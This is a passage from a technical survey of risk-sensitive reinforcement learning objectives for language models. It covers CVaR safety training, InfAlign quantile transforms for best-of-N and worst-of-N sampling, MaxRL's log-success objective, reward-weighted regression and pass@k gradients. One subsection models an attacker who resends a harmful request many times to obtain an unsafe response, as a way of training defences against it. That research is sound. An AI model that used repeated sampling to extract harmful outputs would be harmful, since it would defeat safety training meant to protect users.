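Safe RLHF strictly limits the average cost, yet 7% of its responses were unsafe, which supports the concern that safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. The CVaR version cut this share to 3% and lowered the cost of the worst responses, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its responses won helpfulness comparisons less often. Exponential weights produced nearly the same share of safe responses as the CVaR version and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, probably because they never stop rewarding improvements to ordinary responses. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's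 lead is within the variation between three runs, and the lead for exponential weights is only slightly clearer.

The dominance runs needed two A100 GPUs, while Safe RLHF needed four. They needed fewer because their policy-gradient algorithm has no critic, not because of dominance itself. This difference in algorithms also makes the comparison with Safe RLHF harder to interpret than the one between equal and unequal weights.

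### When training on the tail is worthwhile

Whether CVaR is computed over all responses pooled together or separately for each prompt can matter as much as the choice of α. Suppose half of all prompts are hostile and every response to them gets a reward of −1, while responses to the other, ordinary half get 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The worst half of the pooled responses are then all answers to hostile prompts, so a pooled CVaR with α = ½ leaves out the failures on ordinary prompts. If no better answer to the hostile prompts exists, training on this tail achieves nothing. Taking the worst 10% separately for each prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, includes the failures on ordinary prompts. The drawback is that each prompt needs many responses, since even 32 contain only about three from the worst 10%.

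Right-or-wrong rewards are a poor match for a tail within each prompt. With success rate p, CVaR is

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

With pass/fail rewards and α = 0.2, conditional value at risk is zero until the model succeeds more than 80% of the time. Harder prompts provide no gradient, so the samples drawn for them are wasted. Graded scores avoid this because partial improvements can raise the score of a response that still fails.

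Very rare failures remain hard to train against. A response with a 1 in 10,000 chance appears in only about 1% of batches of 128, and at α = 0.1 it makes up a thousandth of the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues took their gradual schedule from an earlier method, CeSoR, which also sampled poor conditions more often. They didn't adopt this sampling, but they made 30% of the training prompts toxic in the two toxicity tasks. This makes failures on toxic prompts common enough to learn from, but a rare failure on an ordinary prompt stays as rare in training as it is in use.

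## Rewards reshaped for best-of-N and worst-of-N sampling

A developer can also derive a risk attitude from how people will use the model's outputs. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from a known inference procedure, such as best-of-N sampling, and work out which reward transform prepares a model for it. They optimize the inference-time win rate, which is the probability that the trained model's output outscores the reference policy's when both use the same procedure. For best-of-4 sampling, this compares the best of four responses from each model.

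### Replacing a score with its quantile

The method first calibrates the reward by replacing each response's score with its quantile q among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. A response with q = 0.9 outscores 90% of them, with ties counted as half. Any increasing transform of the scores leaves q unchanged, so calibration discards the doubtful spacing between scores and keeps only their order. The rank-based method in *GOPO* also keeps only the order, but it ranks a response against others from the current policy, while q always compares it with responses from the reference policy π0. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

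Balashankar and colleagues estimate q from 100 reference responses per prompt, sampled before training. Their error bound implies a 95% chance that all the estimated quantiles for a given prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones. Calibration took about 29% of total training time.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the even spread of q to calculate Z, the constant in the formula for the optimal policy. With q as the reward, Z equals τ(exp(1/τ) − 1) on every prompt. The ideal probability of a single stored response then follows from its quantile, and the model can learn it by regression. If the rewards were instead normally distributed raw scores, estimating Z at τ = 0.1 would take about 10^40 samples.

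### From an inference procedure to a transform

Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any inference procedure, ordinary KL-penalized training on some transformed reward gives the best policy for that procedure. This much follows from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, because the reward τ log(π*/π0) makes any chosen π* optimal. But a developer would have to know π* already to compute that reward. The more useful result is a condition on the transformed reward u:

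u(x, y) = ∂W/∂π(y | x), evaluated at π = π*,

where W is the inference-time win rate. The reward for a response is the rate at which W rises as the policy gives that response more probability. Because u depends on π* and π* depends on u, the two have to be found together.

With a single sample, W is the policy's average quantile, so the derivative is q itself. The identity transform is therefore exactly optimal for the plain win rate. The other cases require the distribution of the selected output:

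best-of-N: N π(y | x) C(y)^(N−1)
worst-of-N: N π(y | x) (1 − C(y))^(N−1).

C(y) is the quantile of y among the policy's own responses, so C(y)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 draws all score lower. Worst-of-N returns the response with the lowest score.

Let Φ(q) be the transform applied to the quantile, and let F(q) be the fraction of the trained policy's responses whose reference quantile is at most q. The condition then fixes the slope of Φ:

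best-of-N: Φ'(q) = N² q^(N−1) F(q)^(N−1)
worst-of-N: Φ'(q) = N² (1 − q)^(N−1) (1 − F(q))^(N−1).

In best-of-N sampling, moving one response from just below q to just above it changes the result of the contest only if the policy's other N − 1 responses are below q and the reference policy's best response is at q. Both are more likely when q is high, so the slope of Φ increases with q and Φ is convex. With N = 4 and a policy still close to π0, the slope is 0.001 at q = 0.2, 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 8.5 at q = 0.9. In worst-of-N sampling, the slope decreases with q, so Φ is concave.

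Balashankar and colleagues solve these equations numerically and find that simple exponentials do almost as well, with exp(10q) for best-of-4 and −exp(−10q) for worst-of-4. These are exponential utilities with η = 10 and η = −10, applied to quantiles instead of raw rewards. A quantile cannot exceed 1, so exp(10q) flattens at high raw scores. If raw scores are normally distributed, it is convex in the raw score only up to about the 92nd percentile.

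### Three responses and four transforms

Suppose three responses to a prompt have quantiles 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The table sets τ separately for each transform so that training multiplies the odds of the best response relative to the worst by 10.

| Transform | Odds of 0.5 against 0.2 | Odds of 0.9 against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(10q) | × 1.04 | × 9.6 |
| q | × 2.7 | × 3.7 |
| −exp(−10q) | × 8.9 | × 1.1 |

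The convex transform gives the poor and middling responses nearly the same reward, since best-of-N sampling will usually discard both. The concave transform mainly separates the poor response from the other two.

Balashankar and colleagues also give formulas for the win rates and KL divergence under any transform. Neither the language model nor the reward model appears in them, provided that ties are negligible, so a developer can compare transforms without training anything. Setting τ so that every policy has a KL divergence of 0.64 gives these win rates against the reference policy:

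| Transform | One response | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log q | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| q | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| exp(10q) | 74% | 90% | 70% |
| −exp(−10q) | 77% | 72% | 97% |

The logarithm appears here because it underlies best-of-N distillation, which trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N sampling would get from the reference policy π0. The reward log q weights each response by q^(1/τ), which gives the best-of-N distribution of π0 for N = 1/τ + 1. The policy in the logarithm's row is exactly this distribution for N = 4. It nearly matches the identity for one response, but it uses much of its KL budget to separate poor responses from very poor ones. Best-of-4 sampling would remove most of these responses anyway.

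As with raw rewards, the choice of transform stops mattering when τ is small enough. Matrenok and colleagues prove this for strictly increasing transforms with a finite value at q = 1. Quantiles become less informative as a model improves on its reference policy. With 100 reference responses, every response that scores higher than all of them gets q = 1, however much better it is. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy periodically.

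With right-or-wrong rewards, the quantile takes only two values on each prompt. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, a correct response has q = 1 − p/2 and an incorrect one has q = (1 − p)/2. These always differ by ½, so the identity transform gives every prompt the same reward gap. Under exp(10q), the gap is about 55 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. The convex transform therefore shifts training towards hard prompts, as pass@k does.

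### Experiments with InfAlign

Balashankar and colleagues used PPO at several values of τ to train PaLM-2 S on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The baselines were PPO on the raw reward, two best-of-N distillation methods (BonBon and BOND), and IPO, which targets the plain win rate. The judge was a larger PaLM-2 reward model whose judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time, similar to the agreement between human raters.

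| Task | Inference procedure | Transform | Largest gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | best-of-4 | exp(10q) | 3% |
| Reddit summaries | best-of-4 | exp(10q) | 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | worst-of-4 | −exp(−10q) | 5% |

These are the largest gains along curves of win rate against KL divergence, so typical gains are smaller. Calibration accounts for part of them, since the method with the identity transform and a single response already beat the baselines on both dialogue tasks and matched them on summaries. The exponential transforms did better than the identity under best-of-4 and worst-of-4 sampling, as the theory predicts. Of the two best-of-N transforms, exp(5q) was better for best-of-2 and exp(10q) for best-of-4, but both beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32, so the transform need not match N exactly.

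Balashankar and colleagues also report that spurious cues mislead calibrated reward models less often. They added the word "Sure" to the preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then tested on pairs where the worse response had it. The calibrated model scored the better response higher more often than the uncalibrated model did. This improvement probably comes from fitting a new reward model to the calibrated scores, since exact calibration never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher.

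### Attackers and unlucky users

Worst-of-N sampling represents an attacker who sends the same harmful request N times and keeps the worst response. If 1% of a model's responses to a request are harmful, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Worst-of-N also applies without an attacker. When 100 people send the same prompt, the unluckiest of them receives the worst of 100 responses.

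The average reward under worst-of-N is similar to CVaR, but it weights each response smoothly, by N(1 − C)^(N−1), instead of applying a cutoff. With N = 4, the worst fifth of responses gets 59% of the weight.

InfAlign maximizes a win rate instead of this average, so it is not very sensitive to how severe a failure is, like the rank-based methods described earlier. The model of the attacker is also limited because it holds the prompt fixed, while a real attacker can reword the request.

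Balashankar and colleagues apply the KL penalty to the policy itself, rather than to the output after selection, because they want the model to remain suitable for uses beyond the attacker's procedure. Applying the penalty to the selected output would reduce the problem, by a change of variables, to ordinary training for the plain win rate.

### Later methods for best-of-N

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, reweight GRPO directly, without using reference quantiles. They multiply each response's usual weight by N C^(N−1), where C is the response's estimated quantile among the current policy's samples. For N = 4, the factor is 2.9 at C = 0.9 and 0.03 at C = 0.2. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, estimate the gradient of max@k, an approach covered in a later section. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026)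 extends the training target to any utility of a set of k responses, including best-of-k.

Many such methods need about as many samples per prompt in training as at deployment. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the upper tail of the rewards follows a normal distribution. The expected highest reward among N samples is then approximately the mean of the top quarter of rewards plus a known multiple of their standard deviation, and a small group of samples is enough to estimate both.

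Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on general instructions with 64 samples per prompt and evaluated with up to 512. Compared with a version of GRPO that doesn't normalize rewards, reshaping rewards for best-of-N raised the average best-of-128 score by 1.57 and the average single-response score by 1.71, so this gain is not specific to best-of-N. The comparison with normalized GRPO is more informative, because the gain there was only 0.13 for a single response but 0.59 for best-of-128, as one would expect from a method that targets the upper tail.

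Models trained with a target N of 128 did better at best-of-512 than models trained with a target N of 512, probably because extrapolating farther from 64 samples adds noise.

### When the scorer at inference is different

Training for best-of-N makes a model depend on the scorer that selects its outputs. In the earlier table, the policy trained with exp(10q) wins 90% of best-of-4 contests if selection uses the training reward. If the scorer at inference is no better than chance, users in effect get a single random response, and the win rate falls to 74%, compared with 80% for a policy trained with the plain quantile.

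The derivation also fails when a different scorer selects the response, because Φ can be a function of q alone only if selection depends on the ranking that q records. Under another scorer, two responses with equal q can have different chances of selection, so no function of q is optimal in general. The condition on u still holds if W includes the actual selector. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version of this, in which one score selects the response and a separate reward evaluates it during training. The developer then has to run the inference-time scorer throughout training.

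A scorer used for both training and selection can still overstate the gain. At best-of-128, Li and colleagues' method beat unnormalized GRPO on 78% of prompts according to the reward model used for both, but a separate AI judge preferred the method's selected response on only 61%. Against normalized GRPO, the figures were 63% and 54%, and with 250 prompts, the 54% could be due to chance.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how much a faulty answer checker harms selection and training, using a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. With a perfect checker, selecting from 32 responses raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. When the checker was wrong 10% of the time, selection raised accuracy to only 53%. Training with the same faulty checker produced 91% of the normal gain in one run and 106% in another.

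Random errors largely average out over many training updates, but selection relies on individual verdicts. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, half of the answers that this checker accepts are wrong, and drawing more samples does not change that proportion. Systematic errors damaged both training and selection. A checker that looked only at the answer's format made selection useless and left training with 16% to 30% of its normal gain.

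Selection can also amplify a scorer's errors as N grows (discussed in a later section). *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that developers cannot find the best N from the scores alone. It therefore estimates the true reward at each N from stored responses, so developers can choose N before deployment.

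## Rejection sampling, reward-weighted regression and the logarithm of success

A developer can select among a model's answers during training as well as at inference. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers a set of prompts, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate the rest. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) lists several uses of this method in language models, including STaR, which trains a model on its own explanations when they lead to correct answers, and part of the training of DeepSeek-R1. The method has a definite objective that is concave in the success rate, even though its steps don't refer to rewards or risk.

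### Correct answers and the gradient of log p

The success rate p on a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) over correct responses. Because ∇π equals π ∇log π,

∇log p = (1/p) Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ ∇log π(y | x) given that y is correct ],

where the sum runs over correct responses. The right-hand side is the average supervised-learning gradient on the model's own correct answers. As Davis and Recht conclude, imitating these answers follows the gradient of log p, while ordinary reward training follows the gradient of p.

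The result depends on giving every prompt the same total weight. If a developer samples equally often from every prompt and pools all the correct answers into one dataset, a prompt with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% success rate. This extra weight cancels the factor 1/p, so the first update follows the gradient of the success rate instead of its logarithm. The result also requires samples from the current policy, since stored answers come from an earlier version.

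To follow log p exactly, a developer can keep sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of correct answers. This takes 1/p samples on average for each correct answer, or 100 samples when p is 1%. The cheaper option is to draw M samples, average the gradient over the correct ones, and skip the prompt if there are none. At least one sample is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, and in that case the expected update is ∇log p. The expected gradient is therefore ∇p multiplied by

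(1 − (1 − p)^M)/p.

Davis and Recht give the function with this slope:

h_M(p) = log p + H_M + Σ (1 − p)^k/k, summed over k > M,

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The sum shrinks as M grows, which leaves log p plus a constant. GRPO's counterpart, for large groups, is 2 arcsin √p, with slope 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table gives the weight that each objective puts on a prompt.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
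|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Own correct answers, M = 16 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Own correct answers, M = 128 | 72.4 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| log p | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Like pass@k, log p gives hard prompts more weight than easy ones. But its weight never falls below 1, while pass@k gives easy prompts almost no weight. GRPO gives a prompt that the model nearly always solves as much weight as one that it nearly always fails.

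### MaxRL and the number of successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the same estimator into a training method called MaxRL. It starts from the series

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, differentiating gives

∇log p = Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k.

Ordinary training keeps only the first term, since pass@1 is p. If the series stops after T terms, the weight on a prompt is (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, the same weight as in the previous derivation with T in place of M. Averaging over the correct answers among N samples therefore optimizes the first N terms without bias, and the developer doesn't need to estimate each pass@k separately.

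In code, MaxRL differs from ordinary training only in the divisor. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of the correct responses and divides by the number of samples N, while MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of successes K. More samples reduce the noise in the gradient under both methods, but under MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

To reduce noise, MaxRL subtracts the average gradient of all N responses. If K responses are correct, each of them gets the weight 1/K − 1/N, and each incorrect one gets −1/N. With 16 responses, a correct one gets 0.94 if it is the only one and 0.06 if eight are correct. MaxRL skips prompts with no correct responses, including the subtraction, which lowers the number of terms in the series for the log of the success probability from N to N − 1.

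### Results on images, mazes and mathematics

Image classification allows a direct comparison with log p, because a classifier outputs the probability of the correct label and standard training maximizes the logarithm of that probability. The MaxRL paper compares standard training of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with MaxRL and ordinary reward training, which both sample labels and reward correct ones. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely tracked standard training. Ordinary reward training made almost no progress from its low initial success rate, even with many samples.

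In a second experiment, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes by training on a million different ones. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that follows the plain success rate. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4 at every pass@k measured, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. The baselines' pass@k was also barely higher than their pass@1, so extra attempts hardly helped.

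The third experiment used limited data, training the small language model SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for up to 50 passes through the grade-school problems in GSM8K. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-response accuracy after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below that of the untrained model. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. Its pass@k stayed above the untrained model's for much of the run.

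Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem, and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-response accuracy. In seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. These savings assume a perfect checker at inference, which is realistic for formal proofs but less so for questions without a known answer.

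The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of emphasizing hard prompts, because GRPO also puts extra weight on very easy ones. The MaxRL researchers suspect that this contributes to GRPO's loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems.

### Whether the logarithm is the right curve

Writing before MaxRL, Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any particular curve h, since all of them share the same unrestricted optimum. They compared choosing h to choosing between logistic and hinge loss, two standard penalties for classification errors. Both losses lead to similar classifiers with enough data, and neither is best for every task. Davis and Recht expected the same of the different choices of h.

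MaxRL justifies the logarithm partly by appeal to maximum likelihood, the usual principle for fitting probabilistic models. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and so maximizes the log-probability of each correct label. Davis and Recht object that log p is a true log-likelihood only if each prompt has a single correct response. MaxRL partly avoids this problem by treating the final answer as the label and the reasoning before it as a hidden variable. A problem whose answer is 42 then has one correct label, however many derivations lead to it. But a programming task has many correct programs, so the likelihood there can only be that of the event "the program passes". Even when log p is a true log-likelihood, a developer may not care about it. Raising p from 0.0001% to 0.1% improves log p as much as raising it from 0.1% to 100%, but only the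 second change gives users an answer they can rely on.

The practical case is stronger, because training runs stop long before the optimum. Suppose each prompt has its own single parameter, the log-odds of success, and training follows the exact gradient. With learning rate times number of steps as the unit of training, the amounts needed to reach a 50% success rate are:

| Starting success rate | Following p | Following log p |
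|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

For one prompt, a developer could make up the difference with larger steps, which is why Davis and Recht say that h doesn't matter in that case. With many prompts and one learning rate, ordinary training would learn the easier prompt long before it made much progress on the harder one. The ImageNet result fits this account, since a classifier that guesses among 1,000 labels starts at about 0.1% accuracy.

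Using the logarithm of success as the objective cannot help when there are no correct answers to imitate. At a 0.1% success rate, 98% of groups of 16 samples contain no correct answer. Davis and Recht stress that every method of this kind needs either the model or the developer to produce correct answers.

MaxRL also improved single-response accuracy, which is more surprising because ordinary training targets that accuracy directly. For a small step of a given length, following the gradient of the average success rate on the training prompts raises that rate fastest. MaxRL's advantage must therefore build up over many steps or come from better generalization to new problems. The experiments support the first explanation. Throughout training, the share of training prompts with at least one correct sample was higher with MaxRL than with GRPO, so more prompts could contribute to later updates.

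None of this favors the logarithm over other concave curves. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the family with weight p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives ordinary training and γ = 1 gives log p. This is the isoelastic family from welfare economics, with prompts in place of people, so γ sets how much priority hard prompts receive. When one of 16 samples is correct, ordinary training multiplies that sample's gradient by 1/16, MaxRL by 1, and the method with γ = 2 by 8.5. Large multipliers make updates noisy, because the whole update for a prompt may depend on one correct response. Zheng argues that the best γ depends on this noise, on the measure of performance, and on how easily each prompt's success rate can change. Zheng also notes that a fair comparison needs updates of equal length, since raising γ otherwise has partly the same effect as raising the learning rate.

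A higher learning rate alone would not easily explain the GSM8K result, because RLOO and GRPO peaked early and had 40 more passes to catch up. The evidence favors log p over the plain success rate and GRPO's arcsine when many prompts start out hard. Zheng reports no training runs, so we don't know whether a value of γ other than 1 would do better. All of these results are compatible with Davis and Recht's expectation that the best curve depends on the task.

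### Weighting samples by a graded reward

Graded rewards don't define a set of correct answers to keep, so reward-weighted regression trains the policy to imitate all of its samples, weighting each by its reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. The method requires positive rewards, which a developer can ensure by adding a constant to every reward.

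The method is an instance of expectation-maximization, a general technique for fitting models with hidden variables. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applies it to language models. For any distribution q over responses, Jensen's inequality gives

log E[r] ≥ E under q of [ log π + log r − log q ].

The expectation step makes the two sides equal by choosing q proportional to π times r. The maximization step keeps q fixed and fits π to q by weighted imitation, which raises the right-hand side. Since the two sides were equal before the fit, the expected reward cannot fall.

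The objective for one prompt is thus log E[r], with the logarithm outside the average. Because the logarithm is increasing, the best policy also maximizes E[r], so the method is risk-neutral. With right-or-wrong rewards, E[r] is p, the probability of a correct answer, and the method reduces to imitating correct answers.

Suppose an unrestricted policy fits the weighted samples exactly. Let Q(a) be the expected return after action a, and V the average of Q over the policy's actions. Each update then multiplies the probability of a by Q(a)/V. In a one-step problem, this raises the expected reward by the variance of Q divided by V. Štrupl and colleagues prove that, with an unrestricted policy and exact values, repeated updates converge to the ordinary optimum, even when the environment is random.

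Progress can be slow when actions have similar success rates. In an example of Russo's, a policy chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes changes the probabilities of choosing them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Under this update rule, the policy would need 110 rounds to choose the better action 90% of the time. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and that the relative gain in a one-step problem equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one. A developer can therefore calculate this gain from the two policies alone.

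Checked answers from a language model are the opposite case, because each response either always passes or always fails. One exact round would raise the success rate to 100% and leave the relative proportions of the correct responses unchanged. The result is the policy that KL-penalized training approaches as τ goes to 0. Real models don't reach it because all prompts share the same parameters.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives an exact formula for one-step problems. After k rounds of reward-weighted regression, the probability of each response is proportional to π0 r^k. As k grows, the policy converges to the best response that has nonzero probability under π0. The policy after k rounds is also the optimal KL-penalized policy for the transformed reward log r, with KL coefficient τ = 1/k. Reward-weighted regression that stops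 early therefore resembles training on a concave transform, even though its final optimum is risk-neutral. For example, it multiplies the odds between responses with rewards of 1 and 2 by the same factor as the odds between responses with rewards of 5 and 10, because the ratio of rewards is the same.

When there are many prompts, it matters whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging over them. MaxRL averages log p over prompts, which gives hard prompts more weight. Xu takes the logarithm after averaging the reward over all prompts, which only rescales the ordinary gradient. Xu's practical algorithm, which passes standardized rewards through a sigmoid, scored higher than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons with Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. In one of those seven, GRPO failed to learn, and in the other six the lead was between 0.5 and 4 percentage points. These results support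 Xu's algorithm as a simpler alternative to GRPO, but they are not evidence for maximizing log p.

### Exponential weights and luck

Many versions of reward-weighted regression weight each sample by exp(r/β), where β is a temperature, instead of by r. If the samples come from the current policy and the weights for each prompt are divided by their average, the update is the gradient of log E[exp(r/β)]. Apart from a constant factor, this is the entropic gradient with η = 1/β.

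The two weightings differ when an action's reward depends on luck. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.5. An exact fit multiplies each action's probability by its average weight, up to a common factor, so repeated rounds converge to the action with the higher average weight.

| Weight on a sample | Average weight, sure reward | Average weight, rare reward | Final choice |
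|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0.5 | sure |
| exp(r/10) | 1.11 | 1.09 | sure |
| exp(r) | 2.7 | 1,102 | rare |
| 1 if r is at least 5, else 0 | 0 | 0.05 | rare |

At temperatures below about 7.3, exponential weighting chooses the gamble, even though the gamble's mean is half that of the alternative. Štrupl and colleagues likewise show that a nonlinear increasing transform can change the optimal policy, which contradicts a claim in a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal that helped popularize the method. The last row of the table represents the common practice of imitating only attempts whose return exceeds a threshold. Russo notes that this can speed up improvement but warns that it may conflict with the true objective, as it does here.

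With a fixed scorer, the reward doesn't depend on luck in this way, because the model can learn to produce the responses that earn 10. One exact round of exponential weighting then gives a policy proportional to π0 exp(r/β), which is the ordinary KL-penalized optimum with τ = β. Luck still matters in the earlier example of plain and technical explanations, because the prompt doesn't show who is an expert. Weighting by exp(r) is risk-seeking there, since it gives the technical style an average weight of 27.8 and the plain style 7.4 even though their mean rewards are equal.

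When rewards are right-or-wrong, wrong answers lose almost all their relative weight as β falls, so the method approaches rejection sampling. The entropic objective therefore approaches log p as η grows, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression*, by Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), uses the weight exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return and V is a prediction of the average return from the same state. Without V, if all the returns from one state are higher by 5, that state counts 148 times as much at β = 1. Subtracting V removes this extra weight, whereas in policy-gradient training it only reduces noise. Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial to performance.

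Their derivation is risk-neutral because the exponent contains the expected return of each action. In the example, the weights at β = 1 would be exp(1) and exp(0.5), so the sure reward would get the larger weight. In practice, the algorithm must estimate the expected return from sampled trajectories. If it uses a single observed return, it exponentiates lucky outcomes before averaging them, which makes the method risk-seeking. Peng and colleagues also cap very large weights to keep training stable, which limits the influence of a rare jackpot.

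Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, argued more broadly that a method that fits a policy to reweighted samples "loses the ability to properly handle risk", and described the result as risk-seeking. In his example, actions −1 and +1 earn high rewards, action 0 earns a low one, and the policy can only concentrate around a single value. Fitting it to good samples at −1 and +1 centers it on 0, the worst action.

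The failure in this example is real, but it isn't a preference for risk, since always choosing 0 gives a low reward with certainty. Xu's guarantee that the expected reward cannot fall covers even policies of limited capacity, as long as the samples come from the current policy. A good policy can therefore move to 0 only if the samples come from another source, such as a dataset that mixes two strategies. A language model is less prone to this failure because it can give high probability to two very different answers and low probability to anything between them. Štrupl and colleagues' convergence proof also contradicts the general claim when the policy is unrestricted and the weight is the reward itself.

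Levine's criticism does hold for exponential weights in a random environment, and the same paper explains why. Treating exp(r) as the probability that a step is optimal, and then conditioning on every step being optimal, gives the multiplicative Bellman equation with η = 1. The agent then plans as if it could make favorable outcomes more likely. Levine avoids this by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed during the calculation so that only the policy can change, which restores the ordinary average over next states.

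### The logarithm at every reward level

The objective log E[r] extends log p to graded rewards but ignores the spread of rewards within a prompt. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose an extension that does not. For rewards between 0 and 1, every threshold c defines a success, namely a reward above c. Their objective, TailRL, averages the log-probability of success over all thresholds:

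∫ log P(r > c) dc, for c from 0 to 1.

Without the logarithm, this integral would be the ordinary expected reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, every threshold counts the same answers as successes, and the objective reduces to log p. For general rewards, the objective's gradient is the sum of (1/k) ∇max@k over all k, just as the gradient of log p is a weighted sum of pass@k gradients.

In training, each threshold has one unit of credit, which the algorithm divides equally among the responses that exceed it. A response's weight is its total credit over all thresholds. If four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, their weights are 0.05, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.62. The best response gets about 12 times the weight of the worst, compared with 4.5 times under reward weighting.

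TailRL is risk-seeking in the earlier choice between a sure reward and a rare one. With rewards divided by 10, the best policy takes the gamble 95% of the time, because the objective is minus infinity for a policy that never exceeds the higher thresholds. Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed reward, so this kind of gamble doesn't arise in their setting.

The TailRL experiments used tasks where good outcomes are rare at first. In mazes, TailRL learned when the starting policy succeeded 0.01% of the time, while methods based on expected reward failed. On a task of locating items on a computer screen, it matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 128 to 256 times fewer samples. On a task of making programs run faster, GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input program unchanged, whereas the best of 1,024 samples from TailRL ran 7.7 times faster.

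## Training for pass@k and max@k

MaxRL's objective, log p, combines pass@k for every k, weighting each by 1/k. A developer who knows how many attempts users will make can instead train for a single k.

### The gradient and the hitchhiking problem

As shown earlier, pass@k training multiplies the ordinary gradient for a prompt with success rate p by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this weight is about 5.6 at p = 0.05 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. It falls below 1, its value in ordinary training, when p exceeds about 0.26. A model that is right half the time succeeds at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, so pass@8 training provides almost no gradient for improving on that prompt.

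The algorithm doesn't know p and has to work from samples. The simplest method treats k responses as one action, with a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. The policy-gradient formula then gives every response in the group the same weight, so a wrong response gets full credit when another in its group is correct. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this hitchhiking. At p = 0.05 and k = 8, it happens to about 30% of wrong responses.

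Hitchhiking does not bias the gradient. A wrong response gets credit only through the other responses in its group, which the model samples independently, so the credit cancels on average over many groups. But it does add noise to each update, and more so as k grows.

### Why incorrect responses receive credit

To reduce this noise, Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, sample n responses, with n at least k, and average over every possible group of k among them. If c of the n responses are correct, each correct response gets the weight k/n. Each incorrect one gets k/n times

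1 − choose(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / choose(n − 1, k − 1),

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. This is the fraction of possible sets of k − 1 companions that contain a correct response. Walder and Karkhanis prove that the estimate is unbiased, and that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when n is less than k.

Removing the credit for incorrect responses, which Walder and Karkhanis describe as encouragement to explore, doesn't change the expected gradient. For each response, one can subtract the result that the others in its group would have achieved alone, since this doesn't depend on the response itself. An incorrect response then gets no credit, and a correct one gets credit only for groups in which all the others are incorrect. Walder and Karkhanis used this version in their main experiments. For right-or-wrong rewards, its weights are exactly those that Zhang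 and colleagues derived separately for RSPO.

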